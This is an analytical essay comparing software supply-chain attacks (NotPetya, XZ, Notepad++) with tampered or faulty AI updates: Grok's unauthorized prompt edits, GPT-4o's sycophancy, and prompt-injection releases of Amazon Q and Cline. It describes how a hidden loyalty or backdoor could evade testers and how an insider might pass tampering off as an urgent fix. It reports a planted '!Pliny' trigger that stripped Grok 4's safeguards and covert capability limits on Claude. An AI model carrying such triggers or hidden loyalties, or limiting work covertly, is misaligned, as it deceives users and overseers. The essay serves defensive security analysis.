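M.E.Doc is an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their tax returns. From April 2017, attackers hid a backdoor in some of its updates. The security company ESET found that the backdoor collected each business's official registration number, so the attackers could tell whose computers they had reached.

On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, a program that made the contents of computers unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't bring the data back. NotPetya spread by itself between machines on a network, so it reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and put the total damage in the billions of dollars.

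The M.E.Doc attackers could have picked out a few victims, as the Orion attackers later did, but they wanted destruction and gave up their backdoor in a day to cause it. Investigators traced NotPetya to the accounting program only after the damage was done. Someone planning a coup might choose targets sparingly for years, like the Orion attackers, then switch to a destructive attack on the last day, when exposure would no longer matter much. The low number of organisations exploited through Orion is therefore little reassurance about that kind of plot.

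### The maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in many versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts that someone using the name "Jia Tan" contributed diligently and effectively to the project for more than two years. The project eventually let this person change its code and act as a maintainer. "Jia Tan" then added a backdoor that affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

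Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor in xz and described it the day it became public. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that the attacker had hidden most of the harmful code in files presented as test data. The name of one file suggested a deliberately corrupted sample, which a compression project might keep to check how its software handles damaged files. A reviewer would expect such a file to look like nonsense. The instruction that unpacked the harmful code appeared only in the project's release packages, so people who read the public source code would not have seen it. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

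Freund, who writes that he is not a security researcher, had noticed that logins on a test version of Linux were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. If the attacker had written more efficient code, the backdoor might well have reached ordinary servers.

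He reported the fault to the Linux distributors rather than to the XZ project, because the evidence pointed to someone inside the project. An employee who suspected a chief executive of tampering with a model would face the same difficulty, and might have no outside group like the distributors to tell.

### Notepad++ and updates for selected users

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. The Record's *Popular text editor hijacked by suspected state sponsored hackers* reports that it has millions of users. In 2025, attackers sent malicious updates to only some of them. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a bulletin from a French computer security team, reprints the developer's account and a statement from the company that hosted the project's website.

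Attackers broke into the hosting company's server that the text editor Notepad++ used to check for updates. They could then send selected users to an address under their own control, and the updater did too little to verify what it downloaded. Everybody else received the genuine program, and the attack did not involve the editor's source code. Early reports in Windows Report's *Notepad++ Updates Hijacked in State-Sponsored Attack, Developers Respond* described the targets as telecommunications and financial users in East Asia. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State Sponsored* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, repeats another source's attribution of the attack to the Chinese group Lotus Blossom. The developer says only that several researchers think a Chinese state group was likely responsible.

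The hosting company found that the attackers lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, when it updated the machine's basic software. They still had passwords for its internal services that could have let them redirect users until 2 December. The outside experts think the attacks had stopped by 10 November. Either way, the attackers may have continued for more than two months after losing access to the server, because nobody had changed the passwords.

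Selective delivery defeats one of the easiest checks, which is to download the update again and compare the copies. The developer and any researcher outside the target group would have received a clean copy. With Orion, every customer received the same altered file and the attackers chose their targets later, so anyone with a copy could study it. An AI company could send chosen accounts to a different version far more easily than the Notepad++ attackers could redirect downloads, because it already chooses which model answers each request.

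### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which had helped investigate the Orion attack, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, and the disruption spread around the world within hours.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program protects computers against intruders and runs in the most privileged part of Windows. The company releases new versions of the program, which customers can choose to install late, and also sends out small content files that help the program recognise new kinds of attack. The bad update was a content file. It made the program look for a twenty-first value in a list of twenty, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had a bug and passed the file. The company then sent it to all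 customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older version of the program.

An AI company's system prompt and filters are in some ways like those content files. They are small and change often, and an operator may need to change them quickly when someone finds a new form of misuse. An attacker would look for the route with the fewest checks, and the CrowdStrike accident shows that an update sent through such a route can still stop a computer from starting.

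CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed often couldn't stay running long enough to download the repair. Staff had to restart many of them by hand, sometimes over several days.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Customers installed the Orion update because they trusted SolarWinds, and businesses that use a hosted model trust its developer in much the same way. Both have little choice, since few could inspect every change. In both cases, an attacker who compromises one supplier can reach customers whose defences may be excellent. The Orion backdoor avoided detection inside some very well-protected organisations.

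Users of hosted AI have even less protection against a bad update than Orion's customers had. FireEye notes that administrators downloaded and installed the Orion updates themselves. Some escaped because they hadn't installed the update, and others because they kept the server offline. Someone who uses a hosted model gets the new version the next time they ask a question, and can't use the model without a connection to the developer. Institutions that run a model inside their own network are in a position closer to that of Orion's customers, and some of them would escape for the same somewhat accidental reasons.

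AI updates most resemble ordinary software updates in the parts of the product made of ordinary text and code. In July 2025 an outsider got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, without changing any model's weights. This kind of attack requires no knowledge of machine learning, and defenders can find the instruction by reading the text or code if they have access to it.

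### Where the comparison fails

Engineers can read code line by line. FireEye examined copies of the Orion backdoor and published how long it waited before acting, the conditions it checked and all 18 commands that the attackers could send. Researchers can look for signs of a backdoor inside an AI model, but no one can yet read the model's weights to learn what it will do, because none of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "write a faulty login check when this contractor's name appears".

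This difference matters less than one might expect, because nobody discovered these attacks by reading the code. SolarWinds' stored source code was clean throughout. The XZ Utils attacker hid the harmful part in the kind of file that people don't read, and a model's weights consist entirely of such files. Tampering with weights also wouldn't cause the slowdown that alerted Freund, because a tampered model of the same design does the same amount of arithmetic for each word it produces.

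People outside the supplier found the first evidence of the Orion, XZ and Notepad++ attacks, and they could investigate because the files were on computers they controlled. A hosted AI model stays on the developer's computers. An outsider who suspects tampering can ask the model questions and save the answers, but only the developer can examine the weights, the system prompt and the record of which version replied, so if the attacker runs the company, nobody independent has access to that evidence.

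A model's bad behaviour may also depend on who is asking. The Orion backdoor treated organisations differently too, but by a fixed procedure that investigators could recover from the file. A model might respond to someone's job, the political leanings they reveal in conversation, or the project they are working on. The same person could get honest help one day and sabotage the next. A tester who didn't resemble the target might never see anything wrong. A victim who noticed the sabotage would have trouble proving it, because models often give different answers to the same question, whereas two copies of an Orion update can be checked for an exact match.

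SolarWinds' own remedy would be hard to apply to model weights. The company now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way. An AI developer can do this for its ordinary code, but a large training run is too expensive to do three times, and repeated runs don't usually produce identical weights.

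Other differences favour the defender. The Orion attackers could test their backdoor and rely on it, because code runs exactly as written. Someone planting a loyalty in a model could not be sure that the model would act on it.

A developer can also roll back a hosted model centrally, as OpenAI did in April 2025, without needing thousands of administrators to act. Customers aren't left with computers that won't start, as they were after CrowdStrike's update. After the Orion attack, by contrast, the US government had to order agencies to disconnect or switch off affected machines. More than a year after the attack was discovered, GAO warned that the attackers might still have hidden access to some networks.

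A rollback doesn't undo what the model has already done. If a tampered coding assistant has spent three months adding weak login checks to its customers' products, those checks stay there after the developer restores the original model, and someone still has to find them. The Orion attackers likewise stayed in their victims' networks after removing the backdoor from new updates. Restoring the old version fixes most of the problem with a chatbot that gave flattering answers, but it may be only the first step in repairing the damage done by an AI agent that writes software or manages accounts.

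### The cost of not patching

Updates are still worth installing despite these cases. NotPetya entered companies through an update, but it spread inside them partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired three months before. It also stole passwords, which let it reach machines that had the repair. In May 2017 another program, WannaCry, used the same flaw without taking over anyone's update channel. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Many of the victims had not installed the free repair.

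The flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, are weaker evidence. GAO reports that they put about 400,000 customers at risk in 2021. But attackers were using the flaws by January and Microsoft didn't disclose them until March, so the earliest victims could not have protected themselves by updating promptly. Patching afterwards fixed the flaws but didn't remove the remote-control programs that intruders had already installed.

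Even the hijacking of Notepad++ partly shows the value of updates. Routine maintenance removed the attackers from the hosting company's server. After the company fixed several flaws, its logs showed an attacker trying and failing to exploit one of them again. The developer fixed the weak updater by releasing a new version, but recommended that people download and install it by hand.

Waiting before installing updates is a possible compromise, but it would have helped in only some of these cases. A month's delay would have protected people from the CrowdStrike file, had the company allowed them to postpone it, and very probably from XZ, since Freund's warning came only five weeks after the first bad release, before most systems had adopted it. It would have done little against the backdoors in M.E.Doc and Orion, which went unnoticed for over ten weeks and eight months respectively. It would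 also have delayed every genuine fix by a month. These are only the attacks that someone discovered, so although they show that an update channel can be captured, nobody can calculate from them how often updates are malicious or whether delaying them prevents more harm on average than it causes.

The balance is harder to judge for AI. WannaCry showed how much harm could come from leaving Windows unpatched, but nobody has measured the harm from leaving a model unrepaired. A model frozen to prevent tampering would keep its known weaknesses, and people who had learned how to get dangerous answers from it could continue to do so. But many changes to AI products have nothing to do with safety. Users could safely wait a month for a friendlier default personality, while a filter that blocks a newly discovered misuse may be needed the same day. A developer could review the first kind of change slowly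 and let the second through quickly, but it would have to guard the fast route especially well, since an attacker inside the company could describe almost any change as an urgent safety repair.

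## Unauthorized and faulty changes to AI products already in use

AI products have also had bad updates, some of them unauthorized. The most public ones happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions in an app and replies on the social network X to anyone who tags it. xAI announced twice in the first half of 2025 that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without approval.

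### Two edits to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. Grok cited an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction was real, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm the change. He didn't name the employee but described them as a newcomer from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

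Users could confirm that the instruction existed because xAI let them read the prompt. They had only Babuschkin's word for who had added it and why. He argued that the episode showed the system working, and users did catch the edit. But his account also means that one employee could change what Grok told everyone without anyone else's approval.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Users who asked Grok how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player earned, got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Late on 15 May, xAI announced that an unauthorized change to the prompt of its X reply bot had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company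 said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

xAI gave the hour when the change began but not when it ended, so all that outsiders can say is that it lasted less than two days. As VentureBeat pointed out, the company gave no name and no technical detail, and left open whether the motive was political, personal or experimental. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" was to blame. That isn't evidence, since a chatbot has no special knowledge of its maker's staff and may simply have been repeating the company's announcement.

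The word "circumvented" could cover several failures. An administrator might have been able to skip the review, a reviewer might have approved the edit without reading it, or the change might have gone in by a route the review didn't cover. Each would need a different remedy. xAI also didn't say how senior the person was, which matters because a rule that stops a junior engineer may not stop an executive.

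xAI made three promises in response. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

### The July failure and xAI's promises

The next failure came less than two months later, on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code that fed into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back old instructions. Staff tested these separately and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, another told it to reflect the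 tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok responded to threads full of hate speech with more hate speech.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the bot's replies. xAI later removed the old code and reorganised the surrounding system. It didn't claim that anyone had broken a rule this time, so by the company's account the change was faulty rather than unauthorized.

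Outsiders had reason to suspect another cause, because xAI had added a line to the published prompt over the weekend of 4 July telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On 9 July, Musk offered a third explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users. This is compatible with xAI's account, since copying a user's tone is a form of compliance, but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting. Outsiders could check the text and date of the weekend's edit, but not those of the instructions that xAI blamed. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness wasn't in the history of the published prompts when he looked for it.

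xAI has kept its first promise by publishing its prompts, but the main weakness is that it published them manually. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google and Meta released nothing for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its own apps, but these don't apply to the API. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in an index of software projects, still listed xAI's collection as public a year after its creation. But the instructions that xAI held responsible for its worst failure were missing from the collection while they were in use. Willison called manual publication inadequate and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into service. Until then, readers have to trust that the collection matches what Grok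 is running.

xAI's promise of better review is harder to assess because it concerns internal procedures. A change to other code introduced the July instructions, so a check that covered only edits to the prompt file could have missed them. xAI has not said whether this happened.

xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so the bot kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. xAI's monitoring may have shortened the episode, but it did not lead to a quick shutdown.

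An AI product can give strange answers even when no one has changed it. In August 2026, Grok accused Musk of crimes and called for his assassination. Users had written those statements in their own X profiles and asked the bot to repeat them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, which found no formal statement from xAI. Later that month, users got nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch. Someone reading a bizarre reply usually can't tell whether it came from an insider's edit, a bug or another user's trick, but the company can if its records are complete.

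### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after it switched off the bot. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder reported similar searches for questions on abortion, free speech and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

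In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". When another user ran a version of the test, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it wrote a long comparison of the arguments despite the one-word limit.

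To check for a hidden instruction, Willison got the model to print its system prompt. The prompt did not mention Musk and included only a request to consult sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model had inferred that it should share Musk's opinion because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

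If that explanation is right, this was not a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it. The model also showed its searches to the user, which a plotter would probably have wanted to hide. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one individual's views on some sensitive questions. The paper is about deliberate loyalties, but this example shows only that a widely used model can favour one person, not that anyone has planted such a preference. "Systematically" also seems a little strong for behaviour that could disappear when a user changed a few words.

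Reading the prompt can't settle the matter, though, because a developer can also shape a model's opinions in training. If xAI had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, the prompt would not show it. Whether the repair worked also depends on the cause. An added instruction may well correct a mistaken inference about whose views to give. But if the model learned the preference in training, the instruction might stop the visible searches, which were users' best clue, without changing the slant of the answers.

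The cause makes no difference to someone who wanted an independent answer and got Musk's, but it matters more for judging the company. A developer that discovers an accidental bias towards its owner and chooses to keep it has made the bias deliberate. To its credit, xAI changed the prompt within a week of release. Months later, Grok was ranking Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* reports that users had provoked some of this on purpose, and that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting".

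### An authorized update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o. The update was authorized and reached everyone who used ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew it for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. Users noticed that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they gave it and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI finished the rollback about five days after the rollout began.

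OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second, three days later, it said it had combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

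OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it, and the company hadn't told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers reported unease, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable A/B results. It expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change prominently, and users had little warning.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early and to describe known limitations when announcing even small updates. Outsiders can read the announcements, but they can't easily check whether OpenAI now gives more weight to an expert's doubts when deciding whether to launch.

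An insider who wanted to change a model's character could learn from this failure. A proposal to reward one more kind of user feedback looks like ordinary product work, and the change might pass every test on its own. But OpenAI's staff didn't foresee how their adjustments would combine, and an attacker would have the same trouble. Deliberately making a model favour one person is also far harder than accidentally making it more agreeable in general.

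### Malicious releases of two coding assistants

Programmers can add Amazon Q to Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. The instruction that an outsider got into its official release in July 2025 told the assistant to delete data from users' computers. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub logs to establish the sequence, in universal time:

- **13 July, 20:10.** An account named lkmanka58 adds the destructive prompt to a file in the project, with a command that runs the assistant without asking the user's permission.
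- **13 July, 20:30.** The same account changes the packaging script so that it includes the file, but only in builds meant for the public. Test builds stay clean.
- **17 July, 20:29.** Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the altered script.
- **18 July, 23:21.** The project removes the change. Three people review the removal, more than usual.
- **19 July, 03:58.** Amazon releases a clean version, about 31 hours after the bad one.
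- **23 July.** The news site 404 Media publishes the story.

Later on 23 July, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explained in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that its automated build system had held an access token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and the release process included it automatically. The instruction never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the bad version and told customers to remove it. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the attacker wanted to expose weak security, and repeats speculation that a working version might have put a million developers at risk. That figure is probably too high for a release that was current for 31 hours.

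AWS did not explain what had alerted its engineers, and outsiders have not found the first step of the attack. The hacker claimed to have obtained the credentials through a proposed code change in late June, but Zenity found no sign of the proposal in the public logs. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, told The Stack that the malicious code proposals were the key missing evidence.

A similar attack in 2026 reached users and worked. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the account of the company that was attacked, Cline, which makes an AI coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports, and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could submit a bug report with instructions for Claude in its title. Such instructions could let an attacker tamper with files that the nightly release process reused, and so get the credentials for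 publishing new versions.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the assistant within half an hour. It also tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used that token to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

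Rizwan calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. The blog that LWN quotes expresses more concern, since OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on. Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens for these releases, and each version now carries a cryptographic record of the source code and the build that produced it. As with Notepad++, the attack was possible because a credential still worked after the repair.

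The attackers did not alter the models behind Amazon Q and Cline, so a developer who tested them that week would have found nothing wrong.

### Which changes people notice

Most of these changes were easy to notice. Grok's replies were public, and readers could see that something was wrong when a question about baseball got a reply about South Africa. If the person behind the May edit had limited it to questions about South Africa, readers might have taken the replies for the chatbot's usual answers.

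People found the less obvious changes mainly because the company had let users see some evidence of them. In February, users could read Grok's instructions, and in July they could watch Grok 4 search for Musk's posts. The covert limits on Claude Fable 5's help with AI development were found the same way. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the protest to one paragraph that critics found in the 319-page system card within hours of the release. If Anthropic had left out that paragraph, users would have had to infer the policy from the model's answers.

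That would have been difficult. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If they had applied to requests at random, a tester who sent 1,000 requests would have had only a 26% chance of encountering at least one. But they would have applied mostly to AI researchers, who might have encountered them often but would still have had to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one.

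Milder faults can also last longer. xAI stopped the July version of Grok after 16 hours, whereas Anthropic left Claude Code's reduced reasoning effort in place for almost five weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic made that change on purpose and needed persuading it was a mistake.

The public record includes only changes that people noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how common harmful changes are. Successful secret edits would be missing from it, but the lack of known cases is not evidence that many exist. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by letting an independent auditor compare their internal records of every change with the changes they had approved. xAI's public explanations of the February and May edits did not include such records.

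## What is known about insider and state access at AI companies

AI companies don't say who can change a deployed model, so outsiders have to use security standards, prosecutions, break-ins and what employees tell reporters to judge how well a company guards its update channel. Nearly all of that evidence concerns theft rather than tampering.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for security at AI companies comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on what it would take to stop different kinds of attackers from stealing a model's weights. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the report. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five levels of protection.

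| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same state hackers when the company is their top priority |

Level 3 groups insiders with criminal gangs, which seems right for an employee who copies files on his own initiative. But a company could reach level 3 and still be exposed to an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service and has a state's help, or to a chief executive, who may be able to have the controls switched off.

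Companies do not announce their security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting parts of level 4. If so, none was close to stopping a determined state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to turn the top level into requirements for data centres, and claims only that such security "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state operation.

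RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale from weights to the techniques that make one company's models better than another's. These techniques are harder to keep secret than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Both RAND scales measure protection against disclosure, not how hard it is to alter the model that answers customers' questions.

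### Why protection against theft does not stop tampering

Model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold it to one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly 12 days of uninterrupted copying, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic described a control of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for its most capable models.

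Someone can tamper with a model without moving any files out of the company, so the limit on outbound traffic wouldn't prevent it. Adding a sentence to the system prompt means sending in perhaps 200 bytes. Changing the model's behaviour through training takes more data and computing power, but an employee could do that work on the company's own machines. Tampering may require only one-time permission to write a small file, whereas stealing the model requires permission to read a huge file for days.

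Limits on outgoing data do hinder one form of tampering, because they make the real weights harder to steal. An outsider planning to swap the model would probably want a stolen copy to modify.

Other controls partly protect against both crimes. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* reports that OpenAI took critical systems offline, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked unapproved outside connections. A hacker abroad can't alter a computer that has no network connection. But a model that answers the public has to be online, and an engineer who updates it will pass the fingerprint scan.

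Theft can also make tampering easier. Internal documents may show how a company filters its training data, who approves a release and which accounts can push one. The cases below are therefore relevant to the update channel, although they mostly involved information theft.

### Insiders and break-ins on the public record

Courts have examined Linwei Ding's case most closely. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. During the same period, he was discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up. While he was in China, an intern used his badge to make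 it look as if he was at the office.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding that the evidence could not prove Ding "knew or intended" at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, less a day. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Reports that still describe him as stealing for China go beyond the remaining convictions, which are for stealing trade secrets. The files would have helped someone build a rival supercomputer, but they gave no control over Google's models.

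No court has yet ruled on the second insider case. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), and had no permission to enter the room. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that OpenAI's security staff found the device two days after he allegedly planted it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation, reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. A court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi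 ministers. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

In 2023 an outside hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to all its staff. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reports that executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023 but not the FBI, because they had concluded that no foreign government was involved. They may have been right, but an intelligence service would have tried to look like a lone hacker, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to tell the difference.

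In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI to demonstrate its weaknesses. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they started with a malicious image on a public forum and reached the company's internal code in under 72 hours, using less than $3,000 worth of AI. Press accounts describe what the researchers could read but leave open whether they could have submitted a change to that code and whether anyone would have stopped it, which matters more for the update channel.

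In October, a start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours, after failing for a few days to do so by hand, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents found flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic used, and reached salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code or weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Infobae notes that Cathedral sells security services and benefits when such findings cause alarm, but Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought they were significant.

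Nobody has shown that Alfozan or Cathedral tried to reach an AI company's models. Alfozan allegedly wanted to hear conversations, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. These cases therefore don't quite support Infobae's conclusion that AI companies keep their models under tight security and that recent intruders failed to get past it.

None of these five cases involved tampering with a model, so far as the companies, prosecutors and hackers have disclosed, but other cases did. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, and that its commercial models were unaffected. Someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without approval while the public was using it. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in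 public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety limits of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. He apparently did the same to Grok 4 by accident. Banerjee says that xAI had trained it on posts from X, which contained many of Pliny's tricks, and that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards.

Insiders have interfered with training and with prompts, and an outsider has planted a working trigger through public data. No insider or state is publicly known to have secretly altered the weights of a model that customers were using. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage rarely want publicity, so a successful operation might well stay secret. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, hid the damage it did to Iranian centrifuges by showing their operators normal readings.

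### What OpenAI's employees warned about

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed senior executives because they were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. They did so months before OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations that summer. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule, and the employees say that no new precautions followed. The account is based partly on messages from the exchange, which the reporters saw.

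Outside researchers described a similar reception. When Hacktron reported its break-in, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that exposed a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The group's report sat in the official queue until one of the researchers directly contacted Stuckey and friends who worked at the company.

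OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acted immediately on the flaws that researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened security in research and testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, told the reporters that other AI companies were not much better.

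Frenkel and colleagues did not investigate who can change ChatGPT once it is in service, but their account is relevant because rules that protect updates take time, as monitoring does. A second approver may be asleep, and a compulsory review can delay a launch. If executives can put the schedule ahead of monitoring, they may also be able to put it ahead of an approval rule.

The Reuters investigation published by NDTV in November found that the complaints began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects they didn't work on, because the company kept most of its code in a single repository. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls, and that the repository doesn't contain the weights.

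According to the Reuters report, three people also said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed-off environments) in which researchers test new models, and that nobody consistently checked those changes for security problems. An insider who altered a testing tool could make a tampered model pass its tests. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

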